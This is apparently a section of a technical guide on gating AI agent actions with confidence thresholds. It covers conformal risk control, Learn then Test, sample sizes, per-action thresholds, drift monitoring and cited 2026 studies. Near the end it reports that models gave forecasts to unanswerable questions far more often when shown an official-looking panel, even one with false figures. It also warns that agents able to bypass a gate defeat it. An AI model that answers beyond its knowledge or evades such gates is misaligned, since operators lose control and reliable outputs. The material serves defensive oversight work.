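| Threshold | Accepted actions | Errors | Accepted accuracy | Net gain if an error costs 50 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 99.0% | 98 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 17 | 96.6% | −367 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 77 | 90.4% | −3,127 |
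| 0.60 | 1,000 | 157 | 84.3% | −7,007 |

The list has only four rows because the score has only four values. An operator who wants at most 2% errors has to accept 20% coverage, since the next threshold gives 50% coverage and 3.4% errors. If the actions had distinct scores, the operator could choose a point in between.

An accuracy target can lead to a different threshold from a comparison of gains and losses. A target of 90% accuracy among accepted actions allows a threshold of 0.80, even though only 80% of the 300 actions with that score are correct, because the more accurate actions above them keep the average high enough. If one error loses as much as nine successes gain, the break-even accuracy is also 90%, and accepting those 300 actions produces a net loss equal to the gain from 300 successes. An operator who knows the gains and losses should therefore pick the row with the highest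 net gain.

Some targets require the gate to stop many actions even if the score is perfect. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share as

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate without a gate and $\alpha$ is the highest error rate allowed among accepted cases. For the log, with $\mu = 0.157$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it is 14.8%. The log's actual score separates actions much less well, so the gate has to stop 80% of them.

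The last step is to test the chosen threshold on fresh labelled cases. The operator picked it because it performed well on the held-out cases, and part of that performance was probably luck.

### When calibration still matters

This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so the scores don't need to be calibrated. That is why the badly calibrated hidden-state predictor of Alves and Vermeersch could still automate most of the work at 95% accuracy.

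Calibration matters when the cost of an error varies from case to case. A sales agent may quote $100 for one order and $100,000 for another, and each needs its own threshold. Nobody can fit a separate threshold for every order value, so the operator has to compute each one from the costs and rely on the score being an accurate probability.

*CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding which tool calls an agent may execute directly, multiplies each action's estimated error probability by the estimated cost of an error. Letting actions through in order of this product halved the average cost-weighted loss compared with ranking by error probability alone. The error probabilities must be on the right scale for this to work. For example, an action with a confidence of 0.99 and an error cost of 400 has an expected loss of 4, while one with a confidence of 0.90 and an error cost of 50 has an expected loss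 of 5, so the second is riskier. Halving both confidences raises the expected losses to 202 and 27.5, which makes the first action look riskier.

A system that multiplies scores across the steps of a plan needs calibrated scores for the same reason. An interface that shows scores to people also needs calibrated ones, because a reviewer will read 0.90 as a 90% chance of being right.

### Conformal risk control

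Two statistical methods choose a threshold with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of labelled cases. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the simpler one, which works with any loss that cannot rise when the gate becomes stricter. Here, each case has a loss of 1 if the gate accepts it and the model is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are $n$ held-out cases, and a gate with threshold $\lambda$ would accept $E(\lambda)$ wrong ones. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

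$$\frac{E(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.02$, the log's threshold of 0.95 passes because 18/1,001 is 1.8%, while 0.80 fails because 78/1,001 is 7.8%. The method therefore selects 0.95.

To see why this works, suppose the operator knew the outcome of the next case. The operator could then pick the lowest threshold at which accepted errors made up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ cases. If each of those cases was equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the new case was an accepted error would be at most $\alpha$. Since the operator doesn't know the outcome, the formula counts the new case as an accepted error. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold cannot increase the loss.

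The guarantee has two weaknesses for a gate. It limits accepted errors as a share of all proposed actions, not of accepted ones. At the chosen threshold, accepted errors make up 1.7% of all actions in the log but 3.4% of the accepted ones. The guarantee also holds only on average over the held-out samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too low.

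Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* to decide when Gemini Pro should decline to answer. Their score compared the model's answer with ten more sampled answers. One version counted the matches. A finer version asked the model how many answers matched and averaged the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They allowed wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions.

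With 3,200 labelled questions about people's schedules, the actual rate was 8.2% for the finer score and 6.5% for the whole-number count. The count's rate was probably further below the limit because its thresholds were further apart. With only ten labelled questions, a third score, based on the answer's log probability, had a rate of 11.0% without the added error, which exceeded the limit, and 9.2% with it.

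They also had to account for labeling mistakes. A language model graded the schedule answers, and a manual check of 100 found that it had accepted four wrong ones. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than measured, a large difference compared with a limit of 10%.

Conformal risk control does not directly cover the error rate among accepted actions, because a stricter threshold can raise it. Suppose 100 actions score above 0.98 and three are wrong, while 400 score between 0.95 and 0.98 and four are wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 increases the error rate among accepted actions from 1.4% to 3%.

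Several papers extend conformal risk control to non-monotone losses, which can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) requires only that adding one more case hardly changes the result. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only as the sample grows large.

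### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, control the accepted error rate directly by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. For a gate, the steps are:

1. List the candidate thresholds and choose a limit $\alpha$ on the accepted error rate and a risk $\delta$ of getting it wrong.
2. For the strictest threshold, count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
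3. Compute the probability of seeing so few errors if the true accepted error rate were exactly $\alpha$. This is the p-value.
4. If the p-value is at most $\delta$, approve the threshold and test the next lower one. Otherwise, stop.
5. Use the lowest approved threshold.

The accepted error rate at the chosen threshold is then at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because testing stops at the first failure, the operator can test many thresholds without a stricter limit for each. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a similar guarantee by computing an upper confidence limit on the error rate at each threshold.

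For the log, take $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The threshold of 0.99 passes easily, with a p-value of 0.002 for two errors in 200. The threshold of 0.95 has 17 errors in 500, or 3.4%, but its p-value is 0.056, so it narrowly fails. The operator has to use 0.99 and gets 20% coverage.

A ceiling of 0.90 on these scores would merge the top two groups. The strictest threshold would then accept all 500 actions and fail the test, so the operator could not approve any threshold.

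The procedure can also stop too early if the strictest threshold accepts too few cases. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, with limits from 5% to 20%. (Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but it tests thresholds in sequence as above.) Depending on the statistical bound, the method approved a threshold in only 51 to 80 combinations. Kotte attributes this to the models' high error rates, but the method probably contributed, because it started at the strictest threshold with at least 20 accepted cases. Even with no errors in 20 cases, the simplest of Kotte's bounds only shows that the error rate is below 27%.

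An operator can avoid this by starting at a threshold that accepts enough cases to pass. The operator has to choose that threshold using only the scores, not the outcomes.

### The number of cases a strict gate needs

If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ accepted cases would be $0.99^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the operator needs this chance to be at most 5%:

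$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

The operator therefore needs 299 accepted cases with no errors. One error raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two raise it to 628. At 20% coverage, the agent has to propose about 1,500 actions to produce 299 accepted cases.

A gate with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-case test, which allows no errors. An operator should therefore plan for more cases and decide the number in advance, because adding cases until the test passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

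The log's top group has 200 cases and two errors, an observed error rate of 1% with a 95% upper limit of 3.1%. The gate at 0.980 loses money if more than about 2% of the actions it accepts are wrong. These 200 actions gained 98 in the log, but at an error rate of 3.1% they would lose almost 120. The results are therefore evidence that this gate is worthwhile, but they don't establish it.

### The assumption behind the guarantees

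Both methods assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. Kotte tested this assumption by fitting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on held-out cases, but claims no guarantee because future cases may differ. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) adjusts the threshold as new outcomes arrive, which is one way to deal with drift after release.

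The methods also need the held-out cases to be independent, so *CASEL* keeps only one random step from each task run.

### An agent controller with imperfect calibration

In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, Wu and Lim (2026) built a gate that reduces calls to an expensive model. A decision model called Jev picks an action from a fixed list and returns a confidence score. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, a stronger language model takes over.

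On 100 test tasks, Jev's scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129, meaning they differed from the observed accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. But they separated good decisions from bad ones well. Wu and Lim measured this by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted decisions, averaged over every share of decisions that could be accepted. The area was 0.019 for Jev's scores and 0.145 for escalating decisions at random (lower is better).

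| Threshold | Coverage of decisions | Tasks completed | Strong-model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 69.1% | 95% | 1.12 |
| 0.70 | 62.9% | 91% | 1.30 |
| 0.80 | 51.4% | 91% | 1.93 |
| 0.90 | 46.8% | 88% | 2.18 |
| 0.95 | 43.9% | 88% | 2.30 |

At a threshold of 0.50, 250 of the 251 decisions the agent executed directly were valid. Escalating a decision did not guarantee a good result, since the strong model on its own completed 88% of the tasks, using 4.10 calls per task.

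The differences in task completion are less certain than those in coverage. Wu and Lim ran each threshold separately, and a second run of the strong model alone gave different outcomes on 15 of the 100 tasks. The threshold of 0.50 was also the best of five on these same tasks. On 60 tasks from another benchmark, the completion rate was 85% at this threshold and 90% for the strong model alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

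### Round thresholds

Many developers choose a round number such as 0.90. In Wu and Lim's test, a threshold of 0.90 would have nearly doubled the calls to the strong model compared with 0.50, with no sign of better results. But in the log of 1,000 actions, 0.90 is too low if one error cancels the benefit of 50 successes.

Testing only a few round thresholds can also miss the range where the choice matters. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models rate their confidence in each piece of information a question required, and let them answer only if the average reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 barely changed coverage (94.5% to 93.7%). Raising it to 0.90 reduced coverage to 87.6% and increased accuracy from 88.8% to 89.7%. Most of the useful thresholds were probably above 0.80, where Şenol tested only 0.90. Testing every distinct average score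 as a threshold would have shown them all.

A new agent has no labelled cases for fitting a threshold. The operator can start by sending every action to a person, whose decisions provide labels across the full range of scores.

### Separate thresholds by action type

A single threshold can hide large differences in accuracy between types of decision. Wu and Lim tested Jev on 1,440 decisions of six types. It made no errors in 720 decisions about retrieving information, choosing ordinary tools and continuing a workflow. When the right choice depended on risk or authorisation, it was correct only 51% of the time. On a separate benchmark, it chose the right function 98.4% of the time but correctly decided whether to call any function only 52% of the time. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.78, so a gate at 0.70 would have let many of them through.

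Equally frequent errors can also differ in how much harm they do. In another test, Wu and Lim varied only the most tempting wrong option. Irreversible errors made up 10.0% of decisions when that option was an irreversible change, but only 1.7% when it was a harmless request for information, although overall accuracy was almost the same (83% and 84%).

An operator should therefore set a threshold for each type of action, based on the harm from an error and whether anyone can undo it. With invented costs, the requirements might look like this:

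| Action | Cost of an error, in successes | Break-even error rate | Accepted cases needed, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email for a person to check | 4 | 20% | 14 |
| Send a price quote | 50 | 2.0% | 152 |
| Delete customer records | 10,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The last column gives the number of cases without an error needed to show with 95% confidence that accepting these actions is worthwhile on average. Each type of action needs its own labelled cases, and testing many types increases the risk of approving a bad gate. If ten gates all had error rates just over their limits, the chance that at least one would pass a 95% test is about 40%. Testing each at 99.5% would reduce this to about 5%, but a limit of 1% would then require 528 cases without an error instead of 299.

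Few operators will ever have 30,000 labelled deletions, so a confidence score alone should not be enough to allow one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies rules that always block certain actions, then rules that always allow low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. The paper classifies actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, and warns that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists low confidence, irreversible operations and sensitive data as reasons to ask a person. A confidence threshold fits after the blocking rules, where it can reduce the number of requests without overriding a block.

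*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) implements blocking rules as ordinary code that checks the tool's name, its inputs and the current state of the database, without calling a language model. If the checking code crashes, the system allows the action so that a bug doesn't block valid actions. For irreversible actions, blocking after a crash is the safer default.

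## Checking the gate in operation

A gate that worked at release can fail later if someone changes the model, the prompt or a line of code between the score and the threshold. Usually nothing crashes, and the only evidence is in the log.

### Signs of a broken gate

Coverage is the quickest thing to check because it needs no labels. In the log of 1,000 actions, a gate at 0.980 accepts 20%. At that rate, a run of 30 stopped actions would happen by chance about once every 4,000 actions, so one is worth investigating.

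| Sign | Likely causes | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage falls to zero | A ceiling below the threshold, new recalibration with an old threshold, or a gate that reads the wrong field | The highest score after each step, compared with the threshold |
| Coverage jumps | A floor, upward rounding, or a missing recalibration step | The same past cases under the old and new versions |
| Many cases share one value | A clamp, rounding, isotonic regression, or a default value after failed scoring calls | The most common value after each step, and the number of failed calls |
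| Accepted accuracy is the same at every threshold | Scores attached to the wrong actions, or a score with no information | AUROC of the raw score, and the identifiers that link scores to actions |
| Accepted accuracy falls but coverage does not | Harder requests, or one badly calibrated group | Accuracy for each type of action |

When coverage falls to zero, the repair depends on the cause. Converting the threshold restores the old decisions if temperature scaling caused the drop, but if a ceiling on confidence caused it, only the raw scores can restore them.

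Coverage also changes when the agent gets different work. An operator can rule this out by regularly rescoring a fixed set of past cases. If those scores change by more than their usual random variation, the cause is in the software.

Some faults don't affect coverage and can be found only by checking labelled outcomes. Suppose a bug attaches each score to the next action in the queue. The gate at 0.980 still accepts 200 of the 1,000 actions, but their accuracy falls from 99.0% to about 84.3%, the base rate. If one error cancels 50 successes, the net gain of 98 becomes a net loss of about 1,400.

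When many cases share the highest score, an operator may have no stricter threshold to move to. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audited Jev, a decision model that gives each option a probability. Jev's provider rounds these probabilities to two decimals, and 728 of 1,000 Portuguese requests got exactly 1.00, of which 724 were answered correctly. Brom also tried a rule that accepts a threshold only with good statistical evidence of 99% accuracy. In more than half of the random splits of the data, no threshold for Jev qualified, so the gate would have accepted nothing.

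### Releasing the score map and threshold together

Operators should version, release and roll back the threshold together with everything that affects the scores, from the model version and prompt to the final rounding. Suppose an operator scales the log's scores with T = 2 and moves the threshold to 0.875. If someone later removes the scaling but leaves the threshold, the gate accepts all 500 actions with raw scores of 0.95 or 0.99, resulting in a loss of 367.

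Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured the effect of changing only the calibration map. They tested Laya on 1,065 synthetic questions with a threshold of 0.9. Refitting its temperatures reduced coverage from 34.0% to 29.0% and the error rate among accepted answers from 16.0% to 5.8%. This was an improvement, but it would have changed the gate for an operator who had planned reviews and costs around the old one, even though the threshold stayed the same.

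The release record should include the values that the software applies, because the configuration file alone can mislead an auditor. Laya's configuration file has a temperature of 0.1006 for questions with 11 or more options, which would multiply the logits by about ten. The software clamps this temperature to 0.5, which still doubles them. On these questions, the model's average confidence was 94.7% and its accuracy was 72.2%.

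Retraining can also remove part of a map. Khan and Misri examined 30 retrained versions of Laya, and none of the saved configurations had separate temperatures for different numbers of options. Their example gate stops every case from a group that has no threshold, which is a sensible default.

Another easy mistake is to read the wrong number. Laya returns both "answer_confidence", the probability of its answer, and "confidence", which measures how concentrated all the probabilities are. The two rank cases almost equally well, but on 1,040 questions their averages were 0.718 and 0.469. A gate that switched from the first to the second with the same threshold would lose much of its coverage. The log should record the exact number that the gate compared with its threshold, as weather researchers advise verifying forecasts as issued.

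### Rechecking after a model update

A model update can invalidate a threshold even when the scores rank inputs as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that use a language model's hidden states to flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the classifier or threshold.

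In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts that were flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so anyone checking only AUROC would have approved every update.

The same problem occurs in other models. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that could decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate differed more than threefold among them. One model's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, fell by 28.0 points when it was used with another model's threshold.

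Shire and Kim could repair their thresholds without new labels by rescoring stored prompts they already knew were harmless. The operator of an action gate can likewise rescore logged actions if the scoring model is the only thing that has changed, because their labels still apply. If the model that proposes the actions has changed, the old labels describe actions it may no longer propose, so the operator needs new ones. The operator also needs to make the same check when a prompt changes.

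If a language model judges the outcomes, its version also belongs in the release record. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that changing the judge's version changed more verdicts than rerunning the same version did, by 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. An apparent drop in accepted accuracy may therefore come from a change in the judge's version.

### Good overall calibration with one bad group

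Brom tested Laya's multilingual version on Portuguese requests to a virtual assistant. Temperature scaling reduced its overall ECE from 0.110 to 0.045, but ECE was still 0.312 for requests about dates and times, and the median across request types was 0.142. ECE tends to be too high in small groups, which explains part of the difference from the overall figure, but probably not a sevenfold one.

A gate with one threshold for all requests is too loose or too strict for a group whose scores are badly calibrated. Brom doesn't report whether the scores for dates and times were too high or too low. If they were about 0.31 too high, answers scored 0.90 would be right only about 59% of the time. If they were too low, the gate would stop many correct answers.

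The overall accuracy of accepted answers can hide poor accuracy in one group of requests. Suppose a gate accepts 450 answers that are 97% accurate and 50 from another group that are 60% accurate. The overall accuracy is 93.3%, which may look only slightly low, but the second group produces about 60% of the errors from a tenth of the answers.

Khan and Misri measured a case where two groups of questions needed opposite corrections. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 11 or more options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, which left a fairly low overall ECE of 0.073. Fitting one temperature for all questions raised it to 0.173.

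They then chose thresholds to keep errors among accepted answers at 10%:

| Method | Coverage | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, one threshold | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| Original scores, one threshold per group | 45.4% | 10.3% |
| One temperature per group, one threshold | 46.3% | 10.5% |

The single threshold had to be very high to exclude the confident wrong answers in one group, so it also excluded almost all the answers from the other groups. Both ways of treating the groups separately fixed most of the problem, but neither reliably met the 10% limit.

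A threshold can also miss its accuracy target in a new group even when the model is well calibrated there. Brom chose a threshold for Jev on English requests, aiming for 95% accuracy, and applied it to the same requests in 51 other language versions. Jev's ECE was at most 0.030 in all of them, but the threshold met the target in only 8. Accuracy on the accepted English requests was 96.2%, only 1.2 points above the target. The threshold missed the target in every version where Jev's accuracy fell by 1.2 points or more. An operator can compute this margin before release to see how small a change in the traffic would make the gate miss its target.

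### Missing outcomes of stopped actions

Nobody observes what a stopped action would have done, so a gate that is too strict produces no evidence of its mistakes. If coverage falls to zero, the log records no new outcomes. Refitting the recalibration map only on accepted actions has a similar problem, because there is no data below the threshold to fit the new map.

If a person handles every stopped action, that person's decisions can serve as labels. But the labelled cases are mostly doubtful ones, so they are of little use for estimating accuracy on accepted actions. Brom's experiments with changing requests had this problem. Brom labelled every stopped action and a random 5% of the accepted ones, and used only the random sample to monitor accuracy on accepted actions.

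That sample gave about 25 labels for every 500 requests, which was too few for a quick response. One system retrained the model when these labels indicated that accuracy had fallen below 95%. The median delay before its first retraining was 1,924 requests after new types of request appeared, and 2,792 after some labels swapped meanings.

Choosing a new threshold every 500 requests worked better. After the two changes, 37% and 21% of the 500-request periods were still below the target, compared with 94% and 96% for an unadjusted gate. But this required 302 and 572 labels per 1,000 requests. When errors increase this much, an operator may do better to suspend the gate and find out why.

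If nobody normally reviews stopped actions, an audit needs a random sample of them, which can sample the most useful scores more heavily. The gate at 0.980 stops 800 of the log's actions. The 300 scored 0.95 deserve the most attention because they would be the first to pass if the operator lowered the threshold. Reviewing 20% of them and 5% of the other 500 takes 85 reviews. The analysis then gives each reviewed action a weight of 5 if it scored 0.95 and 20 otherwise. This works only if every stopped action has some chance of selection and the log records that chance.

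Reviewers may assume that an action is wrong because the gate stopped it. Giving them a mix of stopped and accepted actions, without showing which are which, reduces this bias and provides labels on both sides of the threshold.

Letting a few stopped actions run would give real outcomes instead of opinions, but it can be harmful. If one error outweighs the benefit of 50 successes, each action scored 0.95 does a net harm equal to 1.55 successes on average. Letting stopped actions run is reasonable only when they are easy to undo.

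### A good score that changes no outcome

Even when a score separates right answers from wrong ones well, acting on it may not help. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested systems that replace doubtful answers instead of stopping them. One, a verifier, asks the model the same question in three other wordings and computes the share of answers that match the original. If the share is below 0.5, it replaces the original answer with a new random sample.

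Let $g=1$ if the system replaces an answer, and let $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ be 1 if the original and the replacement are correct and 0 if not. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = P(g=1, Y_0=0, Y_1=1) - P(g=1, Y_0=1, Y_1=0)$$

The first term counts recoveries, where a correct answer replaces a wrong one, and the second counts harms, where the reverse happens. A score could flag every error and no correct answers, but accuracy would not change if all the replacements were wrong too.

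Sethi first tested the verifier with a 3-billion-parameter model on 30 household tasks in a text simulation. The verifier's score had an AUROC of 0.990, but the model completed the same 11 tasks with and without the verifier. When Sethi ran every task three times, the model succeeded in the same 33 of 90 attempts either way, and the runs with the verifier used 4.32 times as many model calls.

Sethi didn't record how often the verifier replaced anything, so the replacements may have failed or there may have been very few of them. The tasks also had only 26 distinct setups, too few to rule out a true effect of up to about 11 percentage points.

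A controlled study with a larger model did count how many answers were replaced. Three systems that could replace answers each worked on 60 arithmetic problems, and none of them replaced any. Accuracy still rose from 93.3% to 95.0%, a difference of one problem. The model's provider had returned different answers to identical requests on that problem, so the gain was probably random. Without the count of replacements, the gain could have been mistaken for a small improvement made by the systems.

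On 60 household tasks, the three systems replaced 1.3% to 4.3% of the model's decisions and completed two or three more tasks than the model alone. Sampling two to four answers and taking the most common one completed four more. A test of a gate should therefore report how often the gate intervened and compare it with a simpler method that uses a similar amount of computation.

**The number of errors limits the test.** A system that replaces only wrong answers can't improve more cases than the model initially got wrong. In the arithmetic study, the model made four errors. If replacements had no real effect, each changed outcome would be equally likely to be a recovery or a harm. The probability that $k$ changes all go in the same direction is then

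$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.125 for four changes and 0.031 for six, so even correcting all four errors could not have produced a significant result at the usual 5% level. Sethi calculates that an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 5 percentage points requires 157 tasks.

A gate that stops actions can't create correct answers, so its benefit is instead the number of errors it stops times $C$, minus the number of correct actions it stops times $B$. In the log, the gate at 0.980 stops 155 errors and 645 correct actions. With $C=50$ and $B=1$, its benefit is 7,105, which turns a loss of 7,007 without the gate into a gain of 98.

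This kind of gate is also hard to test when there are few errors. If a gate stopped 30 of 60 cases at random, it would catch all four errors 5.6% of the time, so catching all four would not be convincing evidence that the gate works. If it stopped only 12 cases at random, that probability would fall to 0.1%, and catching all four would be strong evidence.

### Decisions that do not follow the score

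Everything so far assumes that the score controls the action. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions that nobody can reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. They gave a probability in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, and in 54.0% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

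The average distance of the models' stated probabilities from 50% rose only slightly, from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. This comparison is limited because the prompt asked for a probability only when a model chose to answer. The first average comes from about 30 forecasts and the second from 257, and neither covers the questions the models declined.

In a separate experiment, Aggarwal replaced every number on the panel with a false one. The models gave forecasts in 24.5% of cases when they saw only a price and a few other figures, 37.6% with the real panel, and 36.8% with the false one. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase. Four other models never gave a forecast, and three nearly always did.

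The models could often identify unanswerable questions. When Aggarwal instructed them to check whether a question was answerable before forecasting, they labelled unanswerable questions correctly 90% of the time with the full panel. Across the tests with and without the panel, they gave a forecast in only 0.4% of the cases they had labelled unanswerable. With the full panel, the instruction cut the share of forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.

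Ordinary code could have had a similar effect. With the full panel, only 7.5% of cases led to a forecast at least 15 points from 50%, so a gate that required 65% confidence in either direction would have blocked most forecasts. The models' own decisions followed no such rule. The forecasts that passed the gate would probably still have been poor, because the stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.346, which is worse than chance.

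A confidence score is useful only if the code that executes the action checks it and the agent can't bypass that check. Writing the score into the prompt and leaving the decision to the agent is not enough, even if the score has good calibration and resolution. An auditor can verify this in a test environment by setting every score to 0 and confirming that the agent can't carry out any gated action.
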